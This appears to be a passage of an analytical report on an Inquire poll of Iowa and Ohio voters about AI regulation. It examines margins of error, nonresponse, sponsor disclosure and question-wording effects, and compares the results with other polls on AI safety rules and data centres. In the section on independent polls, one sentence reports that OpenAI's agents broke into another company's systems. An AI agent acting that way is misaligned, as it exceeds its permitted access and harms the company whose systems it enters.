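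With 200 Republicans, Iowa's 11-point lead has a margin of error of 13 points, so it is not secure. Even under the simple formula, Inquire would have needed about 280 Republicans in Iowa, well over half its sample, for the lead to exceed the margin. Ohio's 18-point lead exceeds its margin of about 13 points under the same formula, but YouGov's design effect would widen that margin to almost 20 points, slightly more than the lead.

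Combining the two states gives a more reliable figure. The average Republican lead for safety measures is 14.5 points, with a margin of error of 9.3 points on the simple formula and 13.9 on the stricter one. The lead exceeds both margins, so it is fair to conclude that Republicans across the two states leaned towards safety measures, however they understood the term, but a headline about Iowa Republicans alone would overstate the evidence.

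Marquette Law School publishes separate margins of error for subgroups, which saves readers much of this work. Its margin was 4.5 points for all 838 Wisconsin voters but 6.5 points for the 399 Republican primary voters, so applying the overall figure to the smaller group would understate the margin by two points.

The differences between Iowa and Ohio are also too small to interpret. Support for making chatbots disclose that they are AI was 81% in Iowa and 85% in Ohio, but the margin of error for that 4-point difference is 4.6 points. None of the other gaps between the states on the six measures Stanciuc named is large enough to show that the two electorates disagree.

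### Errors outside the margin

All these calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of voters, apart from some weighting, but most people refuse polls. *Using AI for Political Polling*, by Berger, Schneier and colleagues, reports that Pew Research reached 36% of the people it called in 1997 and only 6% by 2018. Weighting can correct the share of young people in a sample, but not any differences between the young people who answered and those who hung up.

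Nonresponse bias would have to be very large to overturn Inquire's results. If true support for the weakest measure were only 50%, supporters would have had to answer the poll at 2.7 times the rate of everyone else to produce a figure of 73%. With an overall response rate of 6%, that means nearly 9% of supporters responding but only about 3% of the rest. People who distrust institutions are probably less willing to talk to pollsters, and some of them presumably also dislike the idea of government testing. That makes a bias of a few points easy to believe, but not one of 23 points.

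The method of contact affects who answers, and Stanciuc does not report whether Inquire telephoned people, texted them or used an online panel. *What's the Benefit of Interviewers?* (2026), by the research firm CERC, compares a text-only survey with one that mixed several methods. The text-only survey attracted a noticeably different group of people and needed more weighting to resemble the electorate. Change Research's *Florida* (2026) reports recruiting people for a September poll of that state through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram as well as text messages to numbers on the voter file.

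The formula for the margin of error assumes a random sample, so it doesn't strictly apply to online panels of volunteers. The Program for Public Consultation drew its Ohio respondents from such panels and offered them cash or something equivalent. Pollsters use the formula anyway, assuming that weighted volunteers think like other voters with the same characteristics. That assumption often works tolerably well for elections, where pollsters can compare their estimates with the result, but they have no such check for opinions about AI testing. If Inquire used a volunteer panel, its 4.4-point margin of error depends on the same assumption.

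Inquire's test for likely voters is not public either, but a poor test probably wouldn't change the results for the ten measures much. In its Florida poll, Change Research classed about one in six registered voters as unlikely to vote. If Inquire screened out the same share by mistake, and only half of those people supported the least popular measure, including them would lower its support from 73% to about 69%.

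Weighting can also introduce errors. Many pollsters adjust their samples so that respondents' recalled votes match the last election's result. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting found that a disproportionate number of people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer say so. Pollsters who find too few Trump voters then give extra weight to those who still say they voted for him, who are presumably his more loyal supporters. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated that this probably made polls understate support for Democrats by about two points on the standard question about voting for Congress.

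Polls of Iowa's Senate race fit that pattern. CNN had Hinson ahead by 45% to 43% in early October, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Hinson Just Ahead of Turek in Iowa Senate Race* (2026). YouGov, Marist and Suffolk had Turek ahead by one, three and four points. Turek won by about five. Each miss was within the margin of error for a lead, so no single pollster did badly. But all four underestimated Turek, and four independent chance errors would fall in the same direction only one time in eight. Late deciders could explain the shared error as well as recalled votes could.

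Nobody outside the firm seems to know whether Inquire weighted on recalled vote. If it did and ended up with too many Republicans, the error would barely change its AI results. In Iowa, for example, 67% of all voters chose safety measures over innovation. If 42% of the sample were Republicans and half of them chose safety, about 79% of everyone else must have done so. Cutting the Republican share by five points, to 37%, would raise the total to between 68% and 69%. The same error could change the apparent leader in a close Senate race, but Republicans and other voters don't differ enough on AI rules for it to matter there.

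### The missing sponsor

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main professional body for American pollsters. Under its code of ethics, members who release results should name whoever sponsored and conducted the research, and the original source of the money if that was someone else. They should also publish the question wording, how they recruited and contacted respondents, the dates, the sample sizes and the weighting method. Finally, they should state whether the margin of error allows for design effects, which would have answered one of the questions about Inquire's 4.4 points.

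AAPOR cannot compel non-members to disclose anything, and private political pollsters disclose only what they and their clients choose. Organisations can join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, which commits them to routine disclosure. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo published their poll to that standard, and they invite readers to ask for anything missing. Stanciuc could report the firm, the dates, the samples, the margin and the main results from Inquire's memo, but not who paid for the poll.

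Many partisan memos name the client, so leaving it out is a choice. ModSquad, a group that supports moderate Democrats, sponsored the March poll in the Miami Herald. *Florida, Florida, Florida* (Clermont, 2026), a memo Change Research sent to "Interested Parties" in July, named Freedom Project USA as the client and described its aims. Readers who know the client and its aims can decide whether to discount the findings.

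A sponsor has little influence over random error but a lot over what a pollster asks. A client who wants regulation may prefer questions about children and chatbots, while one who opposes it may prefer questions about China and lost investment. Both could get honest answers and publish large majorities. Knowing who paid for the poll doesn't show how much Inquire's wording affected the results, but it helps readers judge which questions might be missing.

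The client also usually decides whether anyone sees the results, as the NRSC did with its memo on Iowa's Democratic primary. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that rival groups in the fight over AI regulation each claimed in March that their side led the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One of them, Public First Action, favours stronger safeguards and gets some of its money from Anthropic. It gave Transformer a poll that put its preferred candidate, Alex Bores, one point ahead with 20% of the vote, but he lost the primary.

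Publishing only the best state results could have raised Inquire's main figures slightly at most through luck alone. If a client polled 500 people in each of five states where opinion was identical and published only the two highest results, chance would add less than two points on average to a figure of 73%. Dropping unpopular proposals would be more misleading, because "every measure won" means little if the client chose the measures after seeing the results. Stanciuc reports that Inquire tested ten proposals and that all ten passed 73%. If those were all the proposals it tested, Inquire hid no failures, though it could still have withheld other kinds of questions.

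Fabricated data is a rarer problem, but it was in the news while Inquire was interviewing. According to the election site Electoral-vote.com's *Polling, Part I* (2026), the polling project FiftyPlusOne asked a firm called Wedgewood Polls for its raw data on a Mississippi race and found it suspicious that the share of Black respondents exactly matched the share in the state's population. FiftyPlusOne then paid for the same survey through the service Wedgewood had supposedly used, and got very different results. A second firm, SoCal Strategies, deleted its website when reporters asked questions. Neither firm had identified its staff. Inquire has a named pollster in charge, and there is no reason to suspect it of fabrication, but these cases show why outsiders ask for raw data as well as percentages.

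The missing name doesn't show that the sponsor had something to hide, or even that there was an outside sponsor, since firms sometimes pay for their own polls to attract business. The memo's advice to candidates doesn't identify who paid either, because campaign committees, advocacy groups and pollsters looking for clients all circulate such advice. The full questionnaire would be more useful than the sponsor's name, because readers could judge all the questions for themselves, including any that Inquire asked but did not report.

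## How much of the support comes from the wording of the questions?

Inquire's wording probably explains why its figures are so high, but support would probably be above half with other wording too. On government testing, the measure with the best comparisons, Inquire found 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio, while other pollsters found between 59% and 80%. The lowest results came from questions that gave the opponents' case and let people answer "not sure".

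### Why a single proposal tends to score well

Inquire seems to have tested its ten measures with single-proposal questions, in which respondents support or oppose one measure without being told of any alternative or cost. Many respondents will not have thought about such measures before. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults, 35% said they had read or heard little or nothing about concerns over AI programs. People who have heard so little can still answer a question about AI rules, and the easiest answer is to support the rule.

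Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. To measure it in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected in 2025) wrote reversed versions of questions about rumours, political facts and democratic norms, and randomly gave each respondent one version or the other. Without acquiescence, the share who endorse a statement should match the share who reject its opposite. Across surveys in the US and China, a larger share endorsed the original statement than rejected its opposite on all but one of 53 questions.

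For example, 80% of Hill and Roberts's American respondents agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed when the statement was that candidates need not accept one. Hill and Roberts assume that the bias is equally strong in both directions, so their best estimate would be the midpoint, 66%, and acquiescence would have added 14 points to the original result. That was a large effect compared with the average of 8.9 points they found where the two versions differed by little more than a "not". Subtracting 8.9 points from Inquire's weakest measure would leave 64%.

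This is only a rough guide, because Hill and Roberts mostly tested beliefs about facts and rumours, and left policy views for later research. People probably have firmer opinions on parental controls than on what the FBI director told Congress in October 2016. Some respondents may also have said yes without reading the questions. After Hill and Roberts fixed a coding error, better-educated respondents looked more prone to acquiescence, which contradicted earlier research. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced this result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents in the original online panel, and concluded that attention checks don't fully solve the problem. If Inquire used a similar panel, some of its yes answers may be poor evidence of what voters think.

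Leaving out a proposal's drawbacks can affect answers even more than acquiescence does. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq and 25% opposed it, according to the Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. When Pew's question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour and 48% opposed. A senator who saw only one of those results would have misjudged how firm opinion was. Stanciuc mentions no drawbacks to any of Inquire's ten measures, though testing before release could delay useful products and age checks could mean handing over an ID.

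Approving or alarming words also raise support. Pew found in 2005 that 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% favoured letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide". Inquire also asked a trade-off question, in which, as Stanciuc describes it, voters chose between "reasonable" safety measures and innovation with fewer rules. Each voter can decide what counts as reasonable, so people who want very different laws can all say yes. Few people oppose "safety", and almost anyone would agree to keep "the most dangerous AI" from enemies, so the 94% support for that proposal in Iowa is unsurprising.

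The order of the questions may have contributed too. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88% of respondents who had just been asked about President George W. Bush said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. If Inquire put its ten proposals before the trade-off question, voters had just considered ten ways AI might go wrong when they answered it.

Still, people bring up AI regulation even when pollsters don't mention it. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud, and the firm recorded and sorted what they said. When asked how they felt about AI, they often mentioned a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. Their views on particular uses were less settled. Most of what they said about AI in war was critical, but when Slingshot told them that the US military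 had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group was supportive.

### Inquire's two formats

A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goals, so they cannot simply agree with a proposal. When Inquire asked voters to choose between safety measures and innovation with fewer rules, 67% in each state chose safety, compared with the 73% to 94% who supported the individual proposals. The drop is what one would expect if the simpler format inflated support.

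But the questions were also about different things. A mother can want controls on her son's chatbot and still think the government should mostly leave the industry alone. The gap also varies by measure. In Iowa it is six points for the least popular measure, 18 for government testing and 27 for keeping dangerous AI from enemies. All three gaps are measured from the same 67%, so wording can't explain all of them.

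Undecided voters also complicate the comparison, since 9% in Iowa and 7% in Ohio chose neither side of the trade-off. Among those who did choose, about 74% in Iowa and 72% in Ohio preferred safety measures, which is close to the support for the least popular proposals. The trade-off was also worded fairly gently. Voters had to accept that the US might not always be first, which sounds much less alarming than falling behind China.

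Inquire could have estimated the effect of wording by taking one measure, such as government testing, and randomly giving half of each state's sample a version of the question that mentioned delays. With about 250 people in each half, this experiment could have detected a difference of roughly seven points or more. Nothing in Stanciuc's account suggests that Inquire tried it.

### The AI Policy Institute's eight questions

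The AI Policy Institute did vary its questions in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters nationwide through online panels on 10 and 11 June, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Eight of the questions dealt with federal oversight of the most advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it had some interest in showing that support survives different wordings, although it describes its research as independent.

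| What the institute asked about | Format | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Choice | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Choice | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | Choice | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | Choice | 65% | 22% |
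| A formal review before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Choice | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% |

The 78% came from a question that offered a weak alternative. Under the "no regulation" option, AI producers would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, a position few people would want to defend. When the alternative was for companies to set their own standards, support for the government's role fell to 62%.

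In the institute's poll, support averaged 68% on the five questions that offered a choice and 65% on the three support-or-oppose questions. In Inquire's poll, choices produced lower support than single proposals. The likely reason for the difference is that the institute's support-or-oppose questions included an argument from each side. Respondents who had just read that testing might slow American AI development could not overlook that drawback. The format therefore matters less than whether the question includes a decent reason to say no.

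The exact wordings in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) support this. The survey contained three statements with no counterargument, and between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with them. One asserted that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should address it, which gave voters who doubted the risk no easy way to say so. The survey's eight support-or-oppose questions, on subjects from testing to whistleblowers, gave both sides' arguments and drew 55% to 71% support. The statements and the policies differed in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording either. But the averages differ by about 20 points among the same respondents over the same two days.

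Support for keeping AI from enemies was lower when the question mentioned a tradeoff. Inquire found 94% and 93% support for the goal. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between it and giving developers the freedom to innovate, 71% chose keeping AI from enemies. When the institute asked about export controls and mentioned the possible damage to American companies, 64% were in favour. Only 16% were opposed, because many of those who didn't support the controls said they were unsure.

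It is less clear how the institute assigned people to the different wordings. It says it used split-sample experiments for several subjects, randomly giving different versions to different groups, but it does not identify the questions or the size of the groups. Its published results mark the questions that only some respondents answered, such as how they voted in 2024. None of the eight oversight questions is marked this way, so apparently all 1,007 people answered all eight.

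If the same respondents answered more than one of these questions, the 19-point range may understate the effect of wording, because people who have just supported one form of oversight may want to be consistent on the next. The range also reflects differences in the policies themselves. The question that got 59% support was about government experts testing models in cooperation with companies, while the one that got 71% was about a bill requiring companies to run the tests themselves. Someone could reasonably support company testing and oppose government testing. Several questions mentioned slower innovation, but none estimated the delay or the expense.

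The institute's data centre questions produced a clearer shift. Asked to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% of voters chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the second option included "AI guardrails", only 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them. The institute worded the ban identically both times and changed only the alternative. Even if only a third of the sample had answered each version, the margin of error on the 19-point fall in support for the ban would be about ten points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

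The institute's conclusion that voters mainly oppose data centres without rules may be partly right, but its guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, not electricity bills, water or noise. Some voters may have taken "guardrails" as a general promise that someone would deal with their complaints. Either way, the 71% in the Heatmap Pro poll who said they would oppose a data centre near home might answer differently if they could set conditions.

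Support for a ban on more powerful AI depended even more on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to almost exactly the same ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was therefore 42 points lower when voters had a moderate alternative. A campaigner could truthfully quote either 63% or 21%, and people would get opposite impressions of what the public wants depending on which figure they saw.

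### Why did the two bans score lowest?

The least popular of Inquire's measures were bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on self-harm instructions, with 73% to 77% support. This is odd, because they address some of the worst things chatbots have done. Stanciuc cites no explanation from the memo, so any explanation is only a hypothesis.

The word "ban" may have put some people off. In an experiment reported by Donald Rugg in 1941, 62% of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% would "forbid" them, although the two amount to the same thing. Other survey results on AI from Iowa and Ohio suggest a smaller effect. In May and June 2026, the Program for Public Consultation asked Iowans about requiring labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images and videos) and about prohibiting deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Support was 87% for the labels and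 84% for the prohibition. In the programme's Ohio survey, the figures were 87% and 86%.

Those results also count somewhat against the idea that many voters had free speech in mind, since campaign advertisements are political speech and most people supported restricting them. But voters could support restricting fake videos because they deceive people, and still worry that a badly written rule on self-harm would stop a chatbot from discussing a novel or answering a frightened teenager. Other voters may want parents, rather than the government, to decide what a child can do with a chatbot. Parental controls had at least 90% support in both states.

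Unclear wording could also have lowered the numbers. A "relationship" might mean a simulated romance or a friendly tutor that remembers a child's name. People reading quickly may also have answered "oppose" because they opposed chatbot relationships, when they meant to support the ban. Such mistakes are unlikely to fully explain why support wasn't higher. If true support were 90%, nearly one respondent in five would have had to misread the question for the poll to show 75%.

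Uncertainty about what the bans would cover seems the most likely of these explanations, given how well the deepfake prohibition did. The full results would help to test this. If the lower support for the bans came with more "not sure" answers, voters were probably confused about the proposals. More "oppose" answers would mean that more of them had a real objection.

### Support after hearing both sides

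In 2025, the Program for Public Consultation asked people about AI testing after showing them arguments from both sides. Respondents read a briefing on AI and a proposal to test programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or medical coverage, and to keep any that failed out of general use. They then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Experts from each side had reviewed the arguments, according to the organization's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

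Between 77% and 84% of people found the arguments in favour convincing, and 59% to 69% found the arguments against convincing. The most effective objection was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. After reading both sides, 79% favoured the proposal. The programme didn't ask for people's views before they read the arguments, so it could not measure how many changed their minds. The nearest comparison is a February 2026 survey of a new national sample, in which 78% favoured a one-line version with no arguments. The two proposals weren't identical and the surveys were six months apart, but the similar results suggest that hearing both sides made little net difference.

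This is the best evidence that Inquire's majorities are real, though the support was milder than 79% suggests. When respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", 70% gave it more than 5. At least nine points of the 79% must have come from people who thought it tolerable at best. Respondents also tended to find arguments convincing, whichever side they supported. In the first pair of arguments, 83% found the case for testing convincing and 60% the case against it, so at least 43% found both convincing.

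The AI Policy Institute's lower figures fit this result better than they seem to. Its questions offered "not sure" as an answer, while almost everyone in the university's survey picked a side. When unsure respondents are excluded, support on the institute's three support-or-oppose questions about testing and review rises to 72%, 77% and 85%. Critics' arguments and the "not sure" option seem to have led many people to say they were unsure, but far fewer to say they were opposed.

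In a real campaign, each side spends what it can, party leaders tell their supporters what to think, and opponents repeat their most effective argument. In 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on ballot measures to require background checks for private gun sales. Polls had found 80% to 90% support for checks on all gun purchases, according to a column in The Hill. Maine's measure lost with about 48% of the vote, and Nevada's passed with just over 50%, although supporters outspent opponents in both states. A drop of the same size, at least 30 points, would reduce the support Inquire found for government testing to 55% or 57% and leave the two bans without a majority.

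Part of the explanation may be that people who are unsure tend to say yes to a pollster, but can keep the existing law by voting no on a ballot measure. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) tested this preference for the status quo in survey experiments on several issues, including background checks. They concluded that it probably explained some but not all of the gap between polls and ballot results, and that the effect was not always in the expected direction.

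The main reply is that voters in Maine and Nevada were deciding on something different from the policy in the polls. A pollster describes background checks in a sentence, while a ballot measure has definitions, exceptions and penalties. Maine's measure covered transfers as well as sales, and opponents warned that people could break the law by lending a rifle to a friend. A voter could sincerely support background checks and still vote against that measure. Nate Cohn of the New York Times had used such votes to question issue polling. The Hill's columnist responded that background-check measures had passed in three of the four states Cohn discussed.

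Background checks are also an extreme case. Robinson and colleagues found that state opinion predicts ballot results, but that large majorities in polls shrink substantially at the ballot box, according to Grossmann in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*. Some measures do keep their support. In a later vote, 86% of Maine's voters backed a ban on foreign spending in ballot and candidate campaigns, compared with 79% nationally in a 2022 poll, according to The Fulcrum.

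AI rules probably fall between these cases. The industry has plenty of money to spend against them, but no group of voters is as attached to unregulated chatbots as many hunters are to their guns. Some measures would also lose more support than others. A requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI is easy to explain and hard to attack, while a testing law would have to specify which models it covered, who ran the tests and how long it could delay a release, and opponents could campaign against any of these details. Ohio's constitution lets citizens put a proposed law on the ballot, so a vote there could eventually test how much support survives a campaign, but Iowa has no such process.

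## Do other polls find the same?

Most other polls find the same. Independent pollsters have repeatedly found that around eight in ten Americans put safety ahead of faster AI development, compared with 67% in Inquire's own trade-off question. Iowa and Ohio look fairly typical of the country on AI rules, although voters there are more likely than voters nationally to trust Republicans on the subject. Large majorities also oppose data centres, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI models.

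### Independent polls

Quinnipiac University ran the poll of independent safety benchmarks that Claims Journal covered on 1 October, surveying 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 86% favoured and 9% opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. Inquire found almost the same support, 85% and 87%, for government testing before release, apparently without mentioning any delay. Mentioning a drawback therefore doesn't always reduce support, although the word "independent" may have raised support for Quinnipiac's version among people who distrust the government.

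Other results suggest that it did help. A 2025 survey by Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, but only 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester. Inquire's voters may have cared more about the testing than about who did it.

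The public seems willing to let the government have the final decision, though. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system.

Questions about the pace of AI produce smaller majorities. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 63%, with 16% unsure.

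Quinnipiac got a higher number than AP-NORC in the same week by asking what companies should do. Given four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together that is 77%, compared with AP-NORC's 64%. Presumably some people who are comfortable with the current speed would still accept a slowdown if it served a purpose.

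The Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October asked registered voters about stricter government regulation of AI. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported it. It also reports that 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Stricter regulation is a harder test of support than Inquire's single proposals, because someone can like parental controls and still think the country has enough rules overall, so 61% among Republicans is quite high.

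Earlier polls found that most adults thought the government was doing too little about AI. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, while 13% thought it was doing enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between mid-February and mid-March, and 65% said the government had done too little.

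From 15 to 18 May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. The poll had a margin of error of three points, and Balara reported that 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm run the Fox poll jointly, which is a safeguard against slanted wording.

Support for AI safety rules was already high before the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown, so these majorities are not just a reaction to that news. The Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall described, published in 2025, asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. Eighty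 percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The wording probably raised support for the rules somewhat, because data security is popular in its own right and "maintain" implies that the rules already exist.

The polls differ on age. In the Fox poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. But AP-NORC found under-30s more worried about AI's speed than people over 60. Young adults may dislike AI more and expect less from government, though results for small subgroups often conflict between polls for no meaningful reason.

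### Polls from groups with something at stake

In the AI Policy Institute's February survey of eight states, including Iowa and Ohio, 81% preferred guardrails on AI and 6% preferred no regulation. In January, the institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts, including Iowa's third, around Des Moines, and 81% preferred guardrails while 8% preferred no regulation. Both surveys combined results from all the places they covered, so neither gives a figure for Iowa or Ohio alone.

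Demand Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, asked a question closer to Inquire's, which was whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them to the public. In its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 79% of 1,700 registered voters said yes and 10% said no. Requiring proof of safety is much stricter than requiring a test, but it got nearly as much support as Inquire's testing measure. Most respondents were probably endorsing the general idea of checking safety before release.

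Another survey, in July 2026, found strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*).

Polls don't always produce the high numbers their sponsors want. In the September poll that Gold covered, which was for Alex Bores's new organisation, half of the 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's poll later that month.

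Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and favours more regulation than most of its competitors, paid for a Massachusetts survey that the MassINC Polling Group released on 20 July. According to the Boston broadcaster GBH, 75% of the state's voters strongly or somewhat supported a bill that would require major developers to write safety frameworks and set up a commission to consider measures such as outside auditors. Average support for nine specific steps was lower, at 56%. The steps included reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protecting employees who report them, and fines of up to $1 million per violation.

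The 19-point gap has at least two possible explanations. Voters may like the sound of a safety bill more than its contents, which would fit the way background-check measures lost support at the ballot box. Or the format may be responsible, because if MassINC asked people to tick the steps they supported on a list, many would have stopped after a few. Either way, the figures were lower in one of the most Democratic states in the country than in the two states Inquire polled, which Trump won easily. This suggests that the questions affected the results more than the place did.

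Published polls from opponents of regulation are much harder to find. The Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup's partner in the 2025 survey, doesn't oppose regulation, but the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it to keep the US ahead in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want to find that Americans would accept slower progress. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort linked to the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, came closer to making the case for speed. In a poll from no later than July 2024, it asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

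Companies that oppose state AI laws spent heavily on the midterms and must have done a lot of private polling. If a poll had shown that voters wanted fewer rules, the companies would have had good reason to release it. None has done so, which is weak evidence that they didn't get that result, though they may have polled mainly on candidates and advertisements.

### What are people willing to give up?

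Pollsters have named different downsides of caution in their trade-off questions. Quinnipiac and Gallup used slower development, as did the 2025 Axios Harris poll about companies. In that poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid advances despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. When Fox News asked in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage AI's risks to the US, while two in ten wanted rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Inquire used the possibility that the US might not always be first.

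| Poll | Cost or competing goal | For safety | Against | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% | 77 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 71 |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slower progress | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% | 61 |
| Inquire, Iowa, October 2026 | US not always first | 67% | 24% | 43 |
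| Inquire, Ohio, October 2026 | US not always first | 67% | 26% | 41 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | about 60 |
| America's New Majority Project, by July 2024 | China becoming the world leader | 50% | 33% | 17 |

More people choose safety in every case, but the margin is smaller when the question raises the possibility of the US losing its lead in AI. The margin averages 67 points in the three questions about slower progress, and 42 points across Iowa and Ohio in Inquire's poll. Most people don't seem to mind waiting longer for better AI, but some object to another country getting it first.

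Mentioning China is not enough to produce this effect. Fox named China and still found a lead of about 60 points. But Fox presented staying ahead of China as a goal, whereas the conservative America's New Majority Project had people think about China winning. The Project was the only pollster in the table to ask the same people the same question twice, so its poll gives the clearest evidence that the prospect of China winning changes minds. The poll is old, though, and the Project had also asked people how far they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply, which would have primed some of them. In another 2024 poll, which the AI Policy Institute shared with TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing China.

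Polling Iowa and Ohio instead of the whole country can't explain much of the difference between Inquire's results and the national ones. Trump's margin in Iowa was about 12 points larger than his national margin, so the Republican share of an Iowa sample should be perhaps six points higher than that of a national sample. Adjusting for this would raise Inquire's 67% only to about 69%, well short of 80%.

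Many people want both safety and a US lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep the rules even if development slowed, so at least 59% must have held both views. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety before innovation, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. People who hold both views can answer each question sincerely without choosing between them. Inquire's trade-off question required at least a mild choice, which is probably why its result is lower.

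AP-NORC had people rate several goals for the government separately, which gives a rough ranking. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Voters don't appear to care about the race with China as much as politicians do, but a campaign focused almost entirely on it could change that.

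### Data centres

In September, 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Stanciuc reported almost the same figure, 71%, from the October Heatmap Pro poll. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) also found for Navigator Research that opposition to local construction had jumped since December and that most people wanted construction to slow down or stop.

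Most opposition to new data centres extends beyond people's own communities. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), about two-thirds of adults opposed them anywhere in the US, and more opposed them in their own community. Support for legal limits was lower. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters favoured restricting construction, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results. Among Republicans, 43% favoured restrictions and 61% wanted stricter regulation of AI, so a fair number want stricter AI regulation but don't support limits on building data centres.

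Opponents of a local data centre mostly worry about its effects on the area. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of them gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Supporters cited jobs (77%), tax revenue (53%) and the potential for a technology hub (47%). Requiring companies to test their models would not lower electricity bills, and cancelling a data centre in Ohio would not make a chatbot safer for teenagers there, because the chatbot would run somewhere else.

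An electrician may want the work of building a data centre and also want strict tests for dangerous AI models. Her neighbour may use chatbots every day and see no need for new laws, but oppose the data centre because of the noise from its fans. A politician who classed each of them as for or against AI would misread both. Inquire's results can't show how either would vote on a zoning application.

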